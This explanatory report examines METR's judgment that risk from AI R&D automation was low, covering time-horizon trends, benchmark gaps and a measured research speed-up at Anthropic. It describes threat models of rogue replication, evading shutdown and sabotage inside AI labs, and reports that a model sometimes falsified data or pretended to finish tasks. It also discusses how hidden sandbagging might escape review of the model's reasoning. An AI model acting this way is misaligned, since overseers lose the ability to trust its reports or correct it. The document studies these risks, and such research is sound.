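METR fits an exponential because that curve matched the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. It rejects the logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. These reasons support describing past growth as exponential, but they don't explain why it should stay exponential.

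The case for faster growth rests on AI doing more of the research that improves AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI's contribution to research was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. If better models continue to speed up the work on their successors, the doubling time will shrink. However, Cotra also writes that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence it found most informative, so the finding is hard for others to assess.

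Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that progress has sped up but is less sure that the speed-up will build on itself. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and more research labor may be of little use once it runs short. A doubling of speed without such a shortage counts against the view that computing power is already a severe limit, but the limit could still come later. Davidson also attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier. Companies can raise the share of computing power they spend on it only so far, so that source of growth may weaken.

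It is also unclear how widely the trend applies. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, in which models had no external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

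METR's November update included some tasks without checkable answers. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's research, and staff scored the designs. Faisal reports that none of them was good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how fast models are improving at them.

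Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much slower growth on real work than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Many of the horizons in that comparison are Naam's estimates rather than METR's measurements. Naam converted them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so some of the gap could come from the conversion. The criticism is strongest against forecasts that treat a horizon measured on self-contained software tasks as a measure of work in general. It gives little reason to expect a slowdown on those software tasks, where METR's most recent doubling time is shorter than either of the two it used in November 2025.

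## Why did METR judge the risk from AI R&D automation to be low, and was it right?

METR judged the risk to be low because it expected OpenAI's models to stay far below the level needed to make researchers ten times as fast. This appears to have been right, since there is no public evidence that OpenAI or any other company came near a tenfold speed-up in the following six months. But METR's argument did not cover smaller speed-ups, and by late 2026 METR estimated that such a speed-up was under way at Anthropic.

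METR considered two threat models. In AI R&D automation, AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or set off a rapid intelligence explosion in some other way. In rogue replication, AI systems can acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of humans, and evade shutdown. METR thinks an AI takeover is unlikely unless AI systems can do at least one of these. Either could happen inside a company before it releases a model, so METR focused on what OpenAI might develop over the next six months.

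### The argument step by step

METR's case on research automation runs as follows:

1. OpenAI's models continue to improve at the pace of past years for six months.
2. Their 50% time horizons therefore stay below about 20 hours.
3. AI agents do worse at real work than on benchmarks, so even a 20-hour horizon would overstate what they can do in practice.
4. Making researchers ten times as fast would require AI to do nearly all the engineering, with very little human review.
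5. Models with horizons below 20 hours are too unreliable for that.

The six-month period was new. In August 2025 METR had concluded that "incremental" development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous, and had defined incremental as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. The conclusion was partly circular, because it assumed that models would not improve much. METR acknowledged the problem and switched to a fixed period.

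Such models would probably fail more often than not on tasks longer than 20 hours. METR's examples of these tasks include rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it and setting up a service that runs a language model and keeps working when hardware fails. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, so the models would still fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks such as building an expert AI for a new board game.

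The fourth step depends on how long it takes to check code. Suppose an engineer needs ten hours to write a program, and an AI system writes it instantly. If the engineer then spends more than an hour reviewing, correcting and understanding it, the speed-up is less than tenfold. METR thinks detailed review takes more than 10% of the writing time, at least in some areas. Researchers could therefore become ten times as fast only if they stopped checking most of the code closely, which would require very reliable models.

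Work other than coding lowers the limit further. If researchers spend a share c of their time writing code, and reviewing AI code takes a fraction r of the time needed to write it, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − c) + c × r)

METR did not give this formula, but it follows from the same reasoning. When coding takes up all of a researcher's time and review takes 10% as long as writing, the formula gives a speedup of 10. When coding takes up half, the speedup is 1.8. Kwa considers a similar bottleneck in a personal analysis of Anthropic's code output, though others at METR dispute the analysis. If half the work is not coding and extra code cannot replace it, faster coding can at most double total output.

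These limits apply to AI that only writes code, not to AI that also reviews code, plans experiments and interprets the results. METR's argument that OpenAI's models would not get that far therefore relies on the models being unreliable as well as on review time. The argument also covers only the tenfold speed-up. METR's definition includes any other route to a rapid intelligence explosion, such as a smaller speed-up that compounds as better models help build their successors, but METR did not argue separately against those.

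METR considered rogue replication very unlikely for similar reasons. An AI system running independently would have to obtain money and computing power and defend them while law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams tried to find it. METR expected this to require much more complex operations and far greater reliability than its benchmark tasks. METR had no test of the whole process, so this conclusion depends even more on the gap between benchmarks and real work.

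### What METR left out

METR did not assess misuse (including help with biological or chemical weapons), the model's persuasive abilities, or the effects of its widespread use. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), covers some of these. OpenAI treated the model as highly capable in biology and applied the same safeguards as for GPT-5.

METR also did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it has goals its developers did not intend. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, assessed this separately for OpenAI. It found that the model sometimes falsified data or pretended to have finished a task, at rates broadly similar to GPT-5's. It concluded that the model probably could not cause a catastrophe through scheming.

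The most important omission from METR's assessment, given the question it was asking, is sabotage inside AI companies. An AI agent that cannot automate research or survive on its own could still damage safety research or security at the company using it. METR acknowledged that this could contribute to a takeover. It covered such sabotage in its GPT-5 report but left it out this time because it had trouble deciding which kinds to include, and because a convincing assessment might need much closer cooperation with the developer.

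METR's conclusion holds only if the trend does not break. METR could not rule out a break, and it did not estimate how likely one was.

### Do benchmarks overstate what AI can do?

By 2025, METR had two kinds of evidence that good benchmark results don't always carry over to practical work. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks still made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine or organize a simple party. And in a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), even though the best models at the time already had 50% time horizons of about an hour.

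By February 2026 this evidence was out of date. METR had repeated the experiment, and the raw results pointed to some speed-up. METR considered them very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up, because it had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and because it could not reliably measure the working time of developers who ran several agents at once. It still thought that AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier. The new results are a reason not to rely on the 2025 trial, but they don't show anything close to a tenfold speed-up.

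METR's capability update of November 2026 gives newer evidence. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed evaluations that METR's staff found unusable, and scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work than to programming or mathematics. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. This is a reason to expect the gap between benchmarks and research to last, at least for that part of the work.

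OpenAI and Google have since published information on how AI performs in their own research. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

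In November, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* post (2026) on where agents were and were not speeding up its research. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

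A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% time horizon of roughly two to three hours. METR measured a similar horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a year earlier on its self-contained tasks, but recent models reportedly have a horizon of about a work week on METR's newer tasks. If task lengths are comparable across the two kinds of task, METR was right that benchmarks overstate real-world ability, and the overstatement is large.

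Naam makes the same comparison at an 80% success rate and finds even larger gaps. For the same models, Naam's estimates of METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which would be about 12 and 9 minutes.

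There are several reasons not to take these ratios literally. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from other benchmarks, not measured by METR. Critics also told Naam that some of the companies' tasks might be impossible. If a fifth of short tasks fail because the agent lacks access to something or the idea itself doesn't work, even a perfect agent cannot have a meaningful 80% horizon. METR's human times come from people new to the code, who work much more slowly than its maintainers. If OpenAI and Google based their task lengths on their own staff, that difference could explain a large part of the gap.

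Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved.

All of this supports METR's claim that a model with a long horizon is still far from automating research, but it does not show that such a model has little effect on research. A system that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if people give it suitable tasks and can quickly see when it has failed.

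### What the judgment relied on besides tests

METR sent OpenAI a list of questions on 5 November 2025 and received answers to the most critical ones five days later. OpenAI gave it several assurances:

- It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities in the model, and had not directly trained it to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The capabilities METR measured were in line with the increase in computing power used for training.
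- OpenAI knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically.
- It did not rely on the model for critical safety work or evaluations, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them, and some of its tests are weak evidence if the statements are false. For example, METR's search for deliberate underperformance relied on 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning. If OpenAI had trained the model to keep plans to underperform out of its reasoning, the transcripts might not have revealed them. METR had other reasons to doubt that the model was hiding much, including its similar scores on other benchmarks, but OpenAI had supplied some of those scores too.

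METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. METR says that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that it didn't change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. METR could publish anything that depended only on access that later became public, but OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned that "this evaluation shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability".

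OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the model. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, it found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the "High" level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI used five sets of tests:

- paid software engineering tasks
- replications of ten machine-learning papers
- 30 data science competitions
- code changes that OpenAI's own staff had made
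- 20 internal problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day

The model improved modestly on all of them.

The internal problems and code changes resemble an AI company's work more than most of METR's tasks do, so OpenAI's finding adds some evidence. But OpenAI classified only one model, while METR's conclusion also covered six more months of development. The two assessments are also not fully independent, because OpenAI included METR's results in its safety report and METR relied on OpenAI's assurances.

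### The speed-up at Anthropic

A year later, METR examined AI research at another company in much more depth. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

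METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

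METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. The terms set out in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did give METR the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them.

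The assessment also shows why access to internal evidence matters. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. With OpenAI in 2025, by contrast, METR mostly had to accept the company's summary.

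METR's tenfold threshold is for how fast researchers work, while the estimated doubling at Anthropic is for how fast models improve, so the doubling is not a fifth of the way to the threshold. Model improvement also depends on computing power, so making researchers twice as fast need not double the rate of improvement. If that rate rose with the square root of research labor, for example, doubling it would require researchers to work four times as fast. The public evidence is not enough to convert one figure into the other.

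The company and the dates also differ. METR's 2025 judgment covered OpenAI until the spring of 2026, and its assessment of Anthropic ended in late October. The acceleration at Anthropic covers the whole six-month period, but AI probably accounted for a smaller share of it at the start.

Even so, the assessment gives some support to the 2025 conclusion. Months after the period METR had covered, AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that this might change. This makes a tenfold speed-up at OpenAI in early 2026 look unlikely. It doesn't show that the risk was as low as METR thought, because an unlikely event usually doesn't happen, even if it was more likely than estimated.

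The doubling does expose a gap in METR's argument. METR reasoned that unreliable models could not replace engineers, but models can speed up research considerably without replacing them. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized an Anthropic risk report on similar grounds, saying it missed the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

METR paid more attention to such intermediate stages in its later reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
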